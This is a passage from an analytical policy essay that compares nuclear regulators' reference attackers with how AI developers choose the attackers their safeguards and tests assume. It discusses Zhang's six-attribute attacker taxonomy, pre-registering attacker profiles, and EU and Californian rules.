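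According to the web page for GAO's *Nuclear Power Plants*, the NRC has since changed its procedure so that the threat staff give senior managers an initial assessment before the industry comments. But the Union of Concerned Scientists' *The NRC is Regulating Nuclear Security like it’s September 10, 2001* argues that industry pressure later led the NRC to undo some of the improvements. POGO, a watchdog group, objects that commercial plants don't have to protect against the same threats as government sites that hold similar material.

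The principle therefore settles only part of the question. It explains why a power company needn't shoot down aircraft, but the commissioners couldn't use it to decide what to do about a weapon that terrorists could obtain and guards could stop only at great expense. Cost influenced that decision, and nobody had stated how much weight it should have.

Even so, the NRC's process is a better answer to the sceptic than current practice in AI. The operators didn't choose their own attacker, and every plant had to prepare for the same basic threat. Some checking was also possible despite the secrecy. The public never learned the number of attackers, but GAO's staff saw the details, watched mock attacks and wrote a classified report as well as a public one. They noticed, for example, that guards at one plant might have learned about a mock attack in advance.

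### Who would stop the strongest attackers on AI companies

The same division of work is harder to apply to AI. It seems unreasonable to expect a company on its own to hold off a top-priority operation by a leading state. But leaving such attackers to the government works only if the government accepts the job and can do it. An air force can intercept a bomber, but a government may be unable to stop a foreign agency from copying model weights, because the theft can go unnoticed.

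*Closing the AI Security Gap* proposes that companies protect their riskiest internal models at least well enough to stop RAND's OC4 attackers, with technical and financial support from the US government. RAND has outlined several ways to enforce such security standards, including government rules for high-risk developers, authorisation for companies that sell to federal agencies, and certification by an industry consortium. The consortium would be the easiest to set up, but the companies would again be choosing which attacker to defend against.

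Applying the principle to misuse gives an even less definite answer. Police, laboratory suppliers and public health agencies all help prevent biological attacks, and each could assume that another will stop the attacker. But only the developer can refuse to answer a dangerous question, and it loses that ability once it publishes the weights.

An authority would also have to foresee what attackers might do with a model. *Certified Safe* (2024) compares AI with aviation, where regulators can list ways that a flight might go wrong and set a requirement for each. For instance, a flight attendant must have a way into the cockpit if the pilots are incapacitated. *Certified Safe* argues that the risks of frontier AI are too poorly understood for such a list to be reliable without much more research. The same applies to a list of attackers. A nuclear plant has known pieces of equipment that a saboteur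 must reach, but a general-purpose model can help people with tasks that no regulator has thought of.

### Reporting several attackers

A developer could also publish results for several attackers instead of choosing one. Readers worried about expert teams could then look at the result for expert teams, and the developer would gain little by describing the attacker it prefers as the most realistic. The NRC has taken a small step in this direction. A plant that clearly succeeds against the first two mock attacks can volunteer to face a stronger force than the official one, which shows whether its defences fail against a slightly stronger force or only against a much stronger one.

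With this approach, somebody still has to decide whether the company may release a model that is safe with novices but dangerous with trained biologists. The company also still chooses which attackers to include, and results for five attackers offer little reassurance if all five are weak.

Active Site's laboratory trial cost $1.9 million, so testing four classes of attacker at that price would cost about $7.6 million for one generation of models. Large developers can afford that, but they may not find enough suitable participants. Publishing exactly who can get past the safeguards could also encourage those people to try, so a regulator might need to see more detail than the public does.

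Despite these problems, reporting results for several attackers is the best of the five approaches for most purposes. How much risk to accept from trained biologists is partly a question of values. People can debate it openly once they have results for that group, which they won't have if the developer has tested only novices.

### Zhang's six attributes

Comparing results across attackers and companies requires a common way to describe attackers. Zhang proposes six attributes, each divided into four or five tiers:

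| Attribute | Tiers, from weakest to strongest |
|---|---|
| Technical sophistication | Prompts models through existing interfaces; runs models independently; builds tools around them; alters the weights; makes breakthroughs |
| Prior domain knowledge | None; understands concepts and can follow protocols; can plan an approach; works and solves problems independently; innovates |
| Organisational capacity | One to four people; about 4–12 with an informal leader; 12–30 with defined roles; 30–100 under central command; 100 or more with lasting institutional knowledge |
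| Operational infrastructure | Public resources; restricted facilities that others control; the attacker's own facilities; large-scale facilities |
| Money | Under $1,000; up to $50,000; up to $1 million; up to $10 million; more |
| Time | Under a day; up to a week; up to a month; up to six months; longer |

A profile has one tier, or a range of tiers, for each attribute, so it can describe people who fit badly on RAND's single scale, such as a patient expert with no money.

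The money tiers are based on what attackers have spent. Besides the forty European plots, Zhang uses individual cases such as the 2010 stabbing of the British MP Stephen Timms, which cost at most about $75. Because nearly all forty plots fall in the two lowest tiers, the higher boundaries depend on a few famous cases and on current prices for things like laboratories and computing. Zhang calls the top tier preliminary.

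One of Zhang's two sources for time is a study of American terrorism cases from 1980 to 2016, in which 272 of 1,360 cases had usable information about timing. About 5% of these attackers planned for less than a day, a fifth for no more than ten days, and almost all for less than three years. Zhang writes that the middle half took between 20 and 95 days, but the quartiles listed immediately afterwards put the upper limit at 285 days. If the quartiles are right, at least a quarter of the attackers planned for more than nine months, and a test that lasts a few days represents them poorly.

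The other source is the security firm Mandiant's report on network intrusions in 2025, which measures how long attackers were inside a network before detection. The median was 14 days. About 42% of intrusions lasted up to a week, and roughly 12% lasted more than six months. These figures depend on the defenders as well as the attackers, since an attacker caught on the second day may have meant to stay for a year. They also exclude the time attackers spent preparing. Zhang acknowledges that the two sources measure different phases of an attack and treats both as rough proxies.

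The tier boundaries are round calendar units. The boundaries at a week, a month and six months match the bands in which Zhang reports Mandiant's figures, but none matches the quartiles of the terrorism data, which end at 20, 95 and 285 days. Mandiant's bands are only reporting intervals, so neither source is evidence that attackers should be divided at these points. Round units are still acceptable for a common vocabulary, because a month means the same thing to every reader.

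Most of the evidence also predates capable AI. The data on plots end in 2013 and the data on planning times end in 2016, so only the intrusion figures are recent. If AI makes attacks cheaper or quicker to prepare, the tiers will still work as units of measurement, but past attackers' positions on the scale will be a poor guide to those of future attackers.

### Two example profiles

Zhang describes two attackers in full. The first is a radicalised researcher with graduate training in microbiology, who works alone, has less than $1,000 and access to a university laboratory, and has pursued the plan for several months. This person already has much of the knowledge and mainly needs help with planning and logistics. Zhang therefore suggests recruiting participants with PhDs to test whether a model can carry out long planning tasks.

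The second is a group of five criminals with $50,000 to $1 million, good tools and less than a week. They know little about their targets, so Zhang suggests testing how well a model supplies that knowledge over several sessions. The two attackers need different tests, even though someone might call both "moderately capable".

The examples also show how easy the tiers are to misapply. Zhang writes that the researcher has little experience of AI beyond ordinary consumer products. That fits the lowest tier of technical sophistication, but the profile lists the second, which is for people who run models independently. This matters because someone in the second tier could run an open-weight model with no outside monitoring. Similarly, the criminals rent their infrastructure, but the profile lists them in the tier for attackers who own it.

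The taxonomy is a master's project completed at Tsinghua University in June 2026, and Zhang judges it mainly against a published checklist for taxonomies. It would be more useful to test whether several people given the same description of an attacker assign the same tiers. The slips in the examples suggest that they often wouldn't, at least without clearer instructions.

A larger limitation is that the taxonomy describes attackers but doesn't indicate which of them a developer should choose. Its tiers allow 12,500 profiles, and a company could fill in all six attributes precisely for an attacker it already knows it can stop. The attributes also leave out the attacker's aim and willingness to break the law, so Zhang's profiles have to add these in words.

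### Fixing the attacker before testing

Zhang answers the sceptic's worry about hindsight by borrowing from medicine and economics, where researchers register their plans before they see their results. An AI developer would describe its attackers in its safety framework, using all six attributes. When it released a model, it would explain how each test matched those descriptions. An independent body would check both documents and keep a public register of profiles and results, with sensitive details removed.

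Some of the benefit would come from having a shared format. Zhang cites a study of six agencies that rate companies on environmental and social performance. Correlations between their ratings ranged from only 0.38 to 0.71, and 38% of the divergence arose because the agencies measured different attributes. AI developers' tests could diverge in the same way, and readers might not realise that two companies had assumed different attackers.

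Registration would also make it harder to report only the convenient results. Suppose a model is dangerous with five different attackers, and each test independently has a 20% chance of missing this. The chance that at least one of the five tests looks reassuring is

1 − 0.8⁵ ≈ 67%

A company that could choose which test to publish would therefore often have a reassuring one. All five tests would look reassuring only 0.03% of the time, so the register would need to require results for every profile the company entered.

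Registration doesn't prevent a developer from registering only weak attackers. It also gives less protection here than in a medical trial, because a developer has usually tested a similar model a few months earlier and can guess how the next one will do. The independent body would therefore need the power to add attackers to the list, or at least to say publicly that one is missing.

Attackers can also change between registration and release, for instance if someone publishes a new jailbreaking tool. The developer should then be able to add a stronger attacker. If it replaces an attacker with a weaker one, it should have to report the results for both.

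### What the law requires

The NRC sets a reference adversary for nuclear plants. The EU and California instead let AI developers choose their own, and mostly regulate how developers explain that choice.

The European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter* is part of a voluntary code of practice that developers of the most advanced models can follow to meet their duties under the EU's AI Act. It comes closest to requiring a named attacker in its rules on theft. A developer that signs must specify whom its security is meant to stop, including outsiders who don't work for a state, insiders and any other attackers it expects. The code doesn't specify how skilled or well funded these attackers are, so one company could plan for a small criminal group and another for a foreign intelligence service.

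For misuse, developers define risk tiers by what a model can do, and they needn't include an attacker in the definition. They must still write scenarios of how harm could happen, and their testers must be at least as good at drawing out the model's abilities as the attackers in those scenarios would be. Developers therefore have to assume some attacker to test properly, but they choose that attacker when they write the scenarios.

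The code does more to address secrecy. Developers must give the EU's AI Office an unredacted copy of their framework and record how and why they change it. They must also explain why they consider a model's risks acceptable and what would make that explanation fail. An official could use these documents to ask why a company had left trained biologists, for example, out of its threat model.

California's *SB 53* (2025) requires large developers to publish a framework describing how they set and assess capability thresholds. The only possible attackers mentioned in those requirements are the "internal or external parties" who might steal or alter unreleased weights. According to an analysis for the California State Assembly, an earlier draft "does not prescribe any particular standards" for developers' plans, and the final law still lets developers set the thresholds.

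The law does specify some other parts of the threat model. A catastrophe means more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, from a single incident. For weapons, the law covers only "expert-level assistance" from the model, which describes the help but not the person who receives it. The law also excludes information that is publicly available in much the same form from a source other than an AI model. This exclusion sets a baseline without AI, much like the one OpenAI used in 2021.

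For hacking, the definition covers only attacks that a model carries out with no meaningful human oversight. An attack that a criminal closely directs throughout therefore appears to fall outside the definition, however much the model helps. A developer could follow the law without considering the skilled hackers who may gain most from its model.

California requires a developer that makes a material change to its framework to publish the new version and a justification within 30 days. That should cover a change like Anthropic's rewording of its CB-2 threshold, but the law doesn't specify how detailed the justification must be. The developer may also remove details from the published version to protect trade secrets or public safety, if it explains the removal as far as it safely can and keeps the full text for five years. The law prohibits materially false or misleading statements about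 catastrophic risk, but a company that openly names a weak attacker and tests honestly against it has made no false statement.

New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. Zhang cites it alongside SB 53 as a law that requires developers to have safety policies and disclose how they evaluate their models. The Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53* compared the two when the RAISE Act was still a bill, and found New York's liability standard narrower because harm had to be a "probable consequence" of the developer's activities. Neither account mentions a requirement to assume a particular attacker, so New York probably leaves that choice to developers as well.
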